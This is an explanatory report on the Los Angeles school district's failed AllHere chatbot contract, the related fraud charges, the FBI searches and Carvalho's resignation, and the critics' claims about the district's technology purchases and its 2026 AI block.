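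Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times in July 2024 that a task force of outside experts would investigate what had gone wrong with the contract and how the district could improve its bidding. He expected it to finish in about three months. (Fortune (2026) dates this promise to after Smith-Griffin's indictment that November, but he was already discussing it in July.) By March 2026 the task force had published nothing, and it isn't clear that it ever met.

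The district's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct independently of the superintendent, also opened an inquiry in the summer of 2024. The office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere, although they cover 100 newly opened cases and nearly $2.5 million in waste. They may leave the company out because an inquiry can stay confidential while federal agents investigate the same subject. The inspector general, Sue Stengel, left at the end of 2025. Nearly two years after Ed's shutdown, parents still had no official account of what happened to their children's data.

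### The fraud charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin

On 19 November 2024, federal agents arrested Smith-Griffin at her home in Raleigh, North Carolina. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged her with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry up to 20 years in prison, and aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two years. These details come from a press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*. The charges are allegations that prosecutors would have to prove.

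Prosecutors allege that she misled investors about AllHere's finances from November 2020 until the company collapsed. The gap between what she told them in spring 2021 and what prosecutors say was true is very large:

| | What she allegedly told investors | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash on hand | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
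| Customers | Included the New York City and Atlanta school systems | No contract with either |

She raised nearly $10 million this way, according to the indictment, and sought another $35 million from a private equity investor, who declined. Prosecutors say she spent some of the money on her wedding and a down payment on her house. When AllHere's investors and its outside accountant accidentally discovered the discrepancies, she allegedly set up a fake email account in the name of the company's financial consultant and used it to send more false documents to her largest investor.

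Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed conferences in her case three times in 2025 so the two sides could work on a "possible disposition", a way to end the case that is often a plea agreement. The last postponement was for 60 days from 25 September 2025. Keierleber and Moore found no activity in the court file between then and March 2026, and news outlets don't appear to have reported a trial, a new plea or a dismissal since.

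Prosecutors accuse Smith-Griffin of defrauding AllHere's investors, and their announcement doesn't mention a payment to anyone at a school district. Defrauding investors and bribing officials are separate offenses, so even a conviction on every count wouldn't establish that AllHere bribed anyone in Los Angeles.

The charges raise questions about how the district checked its supplier. If the indictment is accurate, AllHere was earning almost nothing in 2020, less than three years before Los Angeles gave it a multi-million-dollar contract. By 2023 it had at least one real customer, in Miami, so its accounts may have looked respectable. It isn't known whether AllHere gave the district the same false figures or customer list it allegedly gave investors. If it did, a phone call to New York's school system would have exposed some of the false claims. But even professional investors with millions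 of dollars at stake allegedly missed the same problems for three years.

### Debra Kerr's commission

Kerr was the largest creditor in AllHere's bankruptcy. She claimed the company owed her $630,000, about 10% of the $6.2 million contract, for helping to close the Los Angeles deal.

The company disputed the debt. At a bankruptcy hearing in 2024, a representative named Jackson told the trustee that he had no invoices to support Kerr's claim and wasn't sure what it involved, The 74 reported. Kerr, who was listening on Zoom, spoke up to say that she had earned the commission and that AllHere had never paid it.

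Kerr's work for AllHere also seems to have extended beyond Los Angeles. In 2022 she was promoting the company in several Florida cities. After Ed's launch, in the company's last few months, AllHere hired a Florida consultant who attended events for two New Jersey school districts, and an invoice described the work as "directed by and in coordination with Debra Kerr", according to WLRN (2026). The consultant employed Richard Carranza, a former New York City schools chancellor.

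On its face, the 10 percent sales commission was a private debt that AllHere owed Kerr for making an introduction. Taxpayers may think that is a lot, especially since Kerr is the superintendent's friend. The commission could become part of a bribery case only if some of the money was meant for an official. No public document or named source alleges that, and Kerr says she never received the commission, so she would have had none of it to pass on.

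Her friendship with Carvalho also raises a possible conflict of interest. He had known her since his years in Miami, and she stood to earn a large sum if the district hired the company she represented. The usual remedy is for the official to disclose the relationship and stay out of the decision. Carvalho says he stayed out of it. It is unclear whether he disclosed the friendship. The 74 requested any conflict-of-interest forms connected with the contract but had not received them as of March 2026.

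### The FBI searches

On 25 February 2026 FBI agents searched Carvalho's home in San Pedro, the district's headquarters and Kerr's home in Southwest Ranches, Florida. A spokesperson for the FBI's Los Angeles office confirmed the California warrants but wouldn't discuss them, according to the Associated Press' *FBI Searches Los Angeles District's Headquarters and Superintendent Alberto Carvalho's Home* (2026). The affidavits setting out the agents' reasons for the searches were under seal.

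To get a search warrant, agents have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime at a particular address, but not that the person who lives there committed it. So the searches mean a judge thought agents would probably find evidence, which is more serious than a rumour but much less serious than a charge.

Most of what the public knows about the subject of the investigation comes from unnamed sources. Blume, Mejia and colleagues reported the next day, in *LA schools face crisis amid federal probe into Superintendent Carvalho*, that it appeared to concern AllHere. Law enforcement sources later said it was tied at least partly to Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor that had brought the chatbot venture to the district, according to Education Week (2026). That sounds like Kerr, though the description is loose. Officially, the authorities have said only that the Florida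 search was linked to the ones in Los Angeles, and as of August they hadn't publicly connected the investigation to AllHere, according to LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026). The sources are probably right that AllHere is involved, since it would be strange to search Kerr's home otherwise, but the investigation may also cover other matters.

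The board called a closed meeting within hours of the searches, and two days after them it voted unanimously to put Carvalho on leave, according to Audacy (2026). Carvalho made his first public statement on 10 March, through a spokesperson and his law firm, Holland & Knight. He denied wrongdoing, said prosecutors had produced no evidence that he broke federal law, and asked for his job back, according to The 74 and *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* by Blume, Winton and Mejia (2026). The board didn't reinstate him.

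### The Miami-Dade background

Carvalho ran Miami-Dade's schools from 2008 until he left for Los Angeles in early 2022. On 19 October 2022, Miami-Dade's school board awarded AllHere a three-year, $1.89 million contract for its text-messaging service. The company collected about $1.6 million of that before it collapsed, according to the Miami Herald. In November 2024, Miami-Dade moved to bar AllHere from doing business with the district for three years because it had abandoned the work.

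Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times he had nothing to do with the Miami contract. The vote took place about eight months after he started in Los Angeles, which supports his account, but the newspaper found that the bidding began while he was still in charge in Miami.

Federal investigators are apparently interested in those years too. The Los Angeles Times reported that a grand jury has subpoenaed records held by the Miami-Dade district's inspector general and by a fundraising foundation that Carvalho oversaw. The inspector general had examined a donation linked to a school vendor in 2020, two years before AllHere won its contract there. Prosecutors haven't said whether the subpoenas concern that donation.

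Kerr had worked for at least one other company that sold to both districts. Rethink Ed, a New York firm that provides wellness and social-emotional materials, got work from Miami-Dade in May 2020 and from Los Angeles about two years later. Carvalho was superintendent of each district at the time. Companies that sell to one large district try to sell to others, and superintendents often go back to suppliers they know. Keierleber and Moore don't establish when Kerr worked for Rethink Ed, or that she was involved in either sale.

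### The board's letter and Carvalho's resignation

Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026, days before the board was due to vote on whether to fire him. He said that schools had to "remain focused on students and learning without distraction" and didn't mention the vote.

Scott Schmerelson, the board president, sent Carvalho a confidential letter on 8 June accusing him of unprofessional conduct and unsatisfactory performance. It listed more than a dozen alleged violations of district policy and, in some cases, state law. LAist obtained the letter in August through a public records request, along with a 12-page reply in which Carvalho's lawyers called the letter a "political hit job". The district blacked out parts of the reply.

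Much of the dispute concerns Form 700, on which California officials must report outside income, gifts and investments every year so the public can check for conflicts of interest.

| What the board alleged | What Carvalho's lawyers answered |
|---|---|
| AllHere paid $4,633.37 for his travel and lodging to speak at a conference, and he attended dinner events while the contract was being awarded | The district's earlier inquiries into AllHere had cleared him of misconduct |
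| He left about two dozen gifts, trips and consulting payments off his forms for 2022 to 2024 | He never intentionally hid anything, and the events were public and part of his job |
| He missed the 1 April 2026 deadline for his latest form | Federal agents had seized the records he needed, and he had told the district and the state |
| He had his district driver do personal errands | His contract allowed personal use of the car and driver |
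| He asked staff for access to Telegram, a messaging app the district considered a security risk | LAist reported no specific answer |

The letter also covered companies other than AllHere. The board objected to trips paid for by the online mental health provider Hazel Health, the software company Carnegie Learning and LEGO's education division, and to Dodgers tickets from a credit union. Carvalho's lawyers pointed out that the baseball games were teacher award ceremonies that other board members had also attended. They asked why the board had never raised any of this before, and why it had unanimously renewed his contract in September 2025. The second question is fair, because if the trips were as public as the lawyers say, the board could have asked about them years earlier.

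Reports differ on what AllHere paid for. Before the letter was public, sources told the Los Angeles Times that the company had paid for a 2023 trip to the White House, according to EdSource (2026). LAist reports that AllHere paid for travel to speak at a conference and that Hazel Health paid for trips to Washington. LAist's version is more likely to be right because LAist had the letter.

Carvalho's contract entitled him to at least 12 months' pay if the board dismissed him without cause, but not if it dismissed him for cause. His starting salary had been $440,000. The board therefore had a financial reason to look for cause, and Carvalho had one to contest it, so neither document is a neutral account. EdSource reported that he had earlier proposed a settlement of more than $1 million, with the district covering his legal fees, and that the district had offered several months' pay. They had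 no agreement at the end of June. Carvalho resigned before the board could vote, and the allegations never went to a hearing.

When the letters came out in August, his lawyers said the district had investigated thoroughly and found no evidence that he violated federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. But the board had accused him of breaking district policy and state law, which he could have done without violating federal law. The district wouldn't answer questions about the letters or say whether it was still investigating him.

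### How close this comes to a payoff allegation

The allegations about the conference trip and the dinners come closest to a payoff claim in the AllHere case. The board alleges that a vendor gave an official something of value, and that some of this happened while the district was awarding the contract. As LAist describes the letter, the board accused Carvalho of accepting these benefits and failing to report them, but not of steering the contract to AllHere in return.

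The allegations in the Innive case, over the district's student data system, are unproven, but they specify who paid, who received the money and what the company got for it. In May 2026 the district filed its own lawsuit, which claims that one of its managers gave Innive high scores so that it would win work, approved ever larger payments to it and hid the kickbacks through shell companies, according to *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* (Blume, 2026).

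Nobody has publicly made such a claim about AllHere and Carvalho. It would also be strange for a superintendent earning $440,000 to sell a $6.2 million contract for a $4,633.37 trip to a conference, and companies routinely pay the travel costs of speakers who make them look good. If AllHere paid for the trip after July 2023, the company was probably promoting a product the district had already bought. If it paid during the bidding, the gift would look much worse, even if it didn't affect the district's decision.

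Federal investigators may know far more than this. They have Carvalho's devices and files, and their affidavits were still sealed when Keierleber and Moore wrote in March. They could bring a charge, or they could close the case without explanation, as they did with the iPads. The district could answer some of the questions now by publishing the competing bids, the evaluators' scores and any conflict-of-interest forms from 2023.

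## What do Diane Ravitch and other critics say about this record, and does it bear them out?

Two days after Los Angeles school board members learned of the AI block, the education historian Diane Ravitch (2026) wrote in *Los Angeles School District Limits AI in Classrooms* that the district had a "checkered history with technology". Her examples were "massive purchases of a laptop for every student" and "allegations of payoffs by vendors". The record supports both. The purchases were very large, and prosecutors allege that one vendor paid off a district employee. But that case does not involve laptops or AI, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The officials who explained the block did not mention past scandals.

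### What Ravitch wrote

Ravitch served as an assistant secretary of education under President George H. W. Bush and later became a leading opponent of charter schools and vouchers. Her 4 September post covers the district's history in one sentence. She doesn't name a product, a company or an official, and she doesn't say that the history led to the block. She comes closest to explaining the block just before that sentence, where she writes that research keeps finding harm from technology and that parents are pushing against it.

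She spends much more of the post on AI itself. She finds it useful for simple facts, such as who won the 1920 presidential election, but she has had to correct it several times. Once she asked for a state's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, and the chatbot implied that students who weren't "proficient" were below grade level, when the test sets "proficient" well above grade level. Another time it confused a friend of hers with someone else.

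A few mistakes caught by one user can't show how often chatbots go wrong, and Ravitch doesn't say which one she used or when. But the test-score example illustrates a problem for schools. Ravitch could correct the chatbot because she has studied testing for decades, while a tenth-grader would probably have put the wrong answer in an essay.

Her more serious objection is that AI lets students avoid learning. She compares it to copying from an encyclopedia, except that editors check encyclopedias. Students who hand in AI essays, she writes, "are not learning. They are cheating." The experiment in Turkey supports her claim about ordinary chatbots, though she doesn't discuss AI tutors that withhold the answer. This objection doesn't depend on her first one, since students could cheat even more effectively with a chatbot that never made mistakes.

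The post ends with a long quotation from Dana Goldstein's *New York Times* article on the block. Goldstein reported that Nick Melvoin, who led the push for screen-time limits, questioned whether a complete AI ban was wise for older teenagers, who would need to understand the technology. So at least one of the AI committee's three members has doubts about the block in high schools. (Goldstein also reported that students can't use the chatbot helpers inside Google Docs, Sheets and Slides.)

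### What other critics blame

Peter Greene, a retired English teacher, had already given a longer list in *Los Angeles Resolves To Reduce Student Screen Time* (2026), a Curmudgucation blog post about the April resolution. He names the iPads, which he calls a "sweetheart deal", and a batch of software from 2017 that included a program recommended because it was a hit in Uruguay. He is careless with details, giving the price of the software as "$80 or $90", presumably meaning millions, and dating the district's phone ban to 2015, ten years too early. Oddly, he leaves out Ed, the district's best-known AI failure.

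In *Alberto Carvalho*, an essay written after the FBI searches, Los Angeles satirist and parent John Allen Wooden blames the former superintendent's closeness to vendors. He counts at least seven times that Carvalho spoke at one education technology conference. He notes that Carvalho's AI task force included representatives of Google and of ISTE, the technology association that Richard Culatta now heads.

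Wooden's most damaging example comes from Miami. In 2020, he writes, Carvalho bypassed the school board to give K12, an online learning company, a $15 million contract without competing bids. The platform failed at launch, and the board dropped it within days. The Miami-Dade inspector general later rebuked Carvalho for soliciting a $1.57 million donation from K12 to a foundation he ran.

Wooden is less reliable on Los Angeles. He credits Carvalho with giving 545,000 students a device each, but the district bought those devices under Austin Beutner, almost two years before Carvalho arrived. Wooden also cites weak test scores, but these don't show how much of the weakness, if any, was due to technology rather than the pandemic and many other factors. His main charge is that Carvalho was gullible, which he says holds whatever investigators conclude about AllHere. That is sensible, because a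 superintendent who trusts vendors too readily can waste a great deal of money without taking a bribe.

Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens criticizes the companies. When she welcomed the block, she spoke of "corporate influence", K-12 Dive reported. In April her group had called for a policy "not guided by Big Tech talking points", Langreo and Prothero reported.

Natasha Singer, who covers technology in schools for *The New York Times*, makes a fuller version of this argument in her 2026 book *Coding Kids*. She mentioned Los Angeles only for its parents' campaign in Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026), but her account of how companies win over schools fits the district well. The companies give away software, pay for teacher training and supply lessons, partly in the hope of keeping students as customers for life. Apple was doing this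 in the early 1980s. Steve Jobs failed to persuade Congress to pass a tax break for donated computers, but California passed one, and Apple gave a computer to nearly every school in the state.

Singer told Hendrix (2026), in *Natasha Singer Details Tech's Grip on Public Schools*, that companies have promoted desktops, Chromebooks and coding lessons with much the same promises of fairer access to learning and valuable career skills. John Deasy made a similar case for iPads when he called them a civil rights issue. Singer used the term "corporate capture" for an industry's hold over the public bodies meant to regulate it in PBS News' *Technology is reshaping education. But is it helping students learn?* (2026). She also said her book wasn't against technology.

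Most of this influence is legal, and much of it is public. Yu reported, for example, that Google announced its new condition for schools that use its search engine. Byock is therefore right that companies have a good deal of power over the district. But the block reduces that power only a little, since students still work on Chromebooks and in Google Docs.

Butcher and Smith (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, interpret the same events differently. In *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, they call Ed's failure a case study in "graft" and in the need for transparency, but they still want schools to adopt AI, with parental consent, alternatives for students who opt out, and stronger privacy laws.

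Calling this "graft" goes further than the evidence, and Butcher and Smith acknowledge that prosecutors haven't charged Carvalho. They also repeat a report that AllHere bought him tickets at Dodger Stadium, but LAist, which later obtained the board's letter, attributed Dodgers tickets to a credit union. Their point about transparency is much stronger, because the district still hadn't released the competing bids for Ed when The 74 reported on them in March. They think the most effective remedy is to let families leave for other public or private schools, but that wouldn't get the bids published.

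They also cite San Diego, where school board members said they hadn't known that teachers were using AI to grade writing. In September, the elected board in Los Angeles also learned of an important AI decision after staff had made it, though that decision was to take AI away.

### Were the purchases massive?

By any ordinary standard, the record bears the critics out. The district's bond-funded classroom devices cost about $167 million between 2013 and 2019, the pandemic devices had a budget of $77.4 million, and the board approved another $116 million for replacements in 2024. The total is about $360 million, including some training and staff computers. That averages about $80 per student a year over eleven years and roughly 400,000 students, which is much less shocking than the total.

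Some critics use a much larger number. Notebookcheck, a technology site, called the iPad plan a failed $1.3 billion project, but that was the budget for a plan the district abandoned early. Ravitch gives no figure, so she doesn't make this mistake.

Ravitch's phrase "a laptop for every student" is roughly accurate, though many of the devices were iPads. But the district reached nearly every student only with its emergency purchase in 2020, and it is hard to see what else it should have done. A better criticism is that the district had no plan to pay for replacements.

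The size of these purchases also has little to do with AI. The district paid AllHere about $3 million for Ed, less than 1% of what it committed to devices.

### Did anyone allege payoffs, and has anyone proved them?

Ravitch doesn't say which allegations she means. The case involving Innive, a Texas technology company, best fits the word "payoff," though her readers would probably think of the iPads or Ed.

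| Case | Closest thing to a payoff allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPads | Early talks with Apple and Pearson, with no public evidence of a bribe | Federal investigation ended in 2017 without charges |
| Ed | The school board's claim that AllHere paid for a conference trip by Carvalho | Carvalho denies wrongdoing and doesn't appear to face charges |
| Student data system | Prosecutors' claim that Innive's chief executive paid a district employee more than $3 million | Criminal charges and a civil suit, with no reported verdict |

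The employee in the Innive case was a technical project manager who resigned in late 2022. Prosecutors say the chief executive sent her the money through intermediaries, according to Fox 11's *Former LAUSD employee charged in $22M corruption scheme*. The district alleges in its lawsuit that she put a note on her office phone reminding herself to "promote" the company and "redirect more business to" it, Education Week reported. If the note is genuine, it is strong evidence that she favoured Innive, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the company paid her for it.

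Ravitch is right that there have been allegations of payoffs, and she doesn't claim that anyone has proved them. But because she mentions them in the same sentence as the laptops, a reader could easily conclude that companies bribed officials to buy laptops. Innive's contracts were mainly for the student records system.

The closest thing to an official finding against Carvalho concerns the K12 donation in Miami. According to Wooden, the inspector general criticised him for soliciting it. That is serious, but it isn't a finding of bribery, and the money went to a foundation in another district.

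### Does the record explain the 2026 block?

The officials who explained the block presented it as a precaution. They didn't cite the district's past failures in the spokesperson's email or in Pia Sadaqatmal's interview with Dale (2026) for *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*.

Melvoin didn't mention scandals either when he explained the screen-time limits. He blamed habits left over from the pandemic, according to EdCal, and told PBS that he still saw children on screens for hours a day after the phone ban.

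Melvoin came closest among officials to citing past purchases. Van Gelder (2026), in *Eyes on Education*, writes that Melvoin stressed the urgency of overseeing technology contracts, and Melvoin's April resolution ordered a public report on them. But the contract review is separate from the block on AI, and it covers products unrelated to AI.

The record probably mattered indirectly, through the parents. Ed's failure prompted Schools Beyond Screens to start a petition, *Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks*, which more than 1,000 people signed, according to a *New York Times* article that The Star reprinted. The petition asked the district to audit recent technology contracts and make sure the products were "safe, legal and effective". Melvoin worked with the group before he introduced his resolution, and its message resonated with board members, many of them parents, according to Chalkbeat's *LAUSD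 to limit classroom screen time for elementary students*. The same parents then campaigned for an AI moratorium.

They had other reasons besides Ed. Fourth-graders using an AI app to draw the storybook character Pippi Longstocking had got sexualised images, and many parents were angry about YouTube and video games on school laptops. New York restricted AI the same week after a parents' campaign there, so Los Angeles might well have done the same without Ed.

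The timing also casts doubt on the idea that Ed's failure caused the block. The district switched off Ed in June 2024 but let older students use other AI tools for another two years. Carvalho's great enthusiasm for AI may explain the delay. Wooden quotes him telling a conference that schools "cannot be intimidated" by people who fear it. The FBI investigation led to his leave and then his resignation, and staff imposed the block within about ten weeks of his departure. His exit may have made the block easier, but no official has said so.

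### A bad contract doesn't show that the technology fails

A reader could accept every criticism of the district's purchases and still oppose the block. Ed's collapse shows that the district chose a weak supplier, but it doesn't show that a good chatbot couldn't help students. The iPad evaluators never measured learning. The argument that AI harms students has to be based on the learning research, because the district's contracts provide almost no evidence for it.

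Most of the experts who commented on Ed took this view. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reported that Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin warned districts to investigate a vendor even when someone they trust recommends it. Natalie Milman of George Washington University advised them to test a tool with a small group and then ask for public comment. *Los Angeles Unified's AI Meltdown* (Klein, 2024) offered other districts five ways to avoid the same mistakes, which they would need only if they kept buying AI.

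The K12 platform failed in Miami-Dade in 2020, but the district later vetted several chatbots carefully and trained teachers before giving Google's Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students, Singer told Fresh Air. In one English class she visited, Gemini checked whether students' essays had a thesis and enough evidence, and the teacher still planned to read every essay. This doesn't prove that the students learned more, but it suggests that a district can do better after a bad purchase.

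The weakness in this reply is that Los Angeles students will get whatever their district chooses, not necessarily the best AI tutor in a published trial, and the district's record is fair evidence of how well it chooses. Hal Friedlander, a former chief information officer of New York's schools, told *The New York Times*, in the article that The Star reprinted, that most districts are too small to vet technology properly. Los Angeles is large enough to do so. In April it said it had thorough processes for checking privacy, security and educational value, but after the Pippi Longstocking incident it had to work with the software company on stronger content controls.

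Better bidding rules wouldn't fix all of this. Gemini comes at no extra charge with the Google software schools already use, so a district can switch it on for every student without signing a new contract. To vet it properly, the district would need to test free products as well as paid ones.
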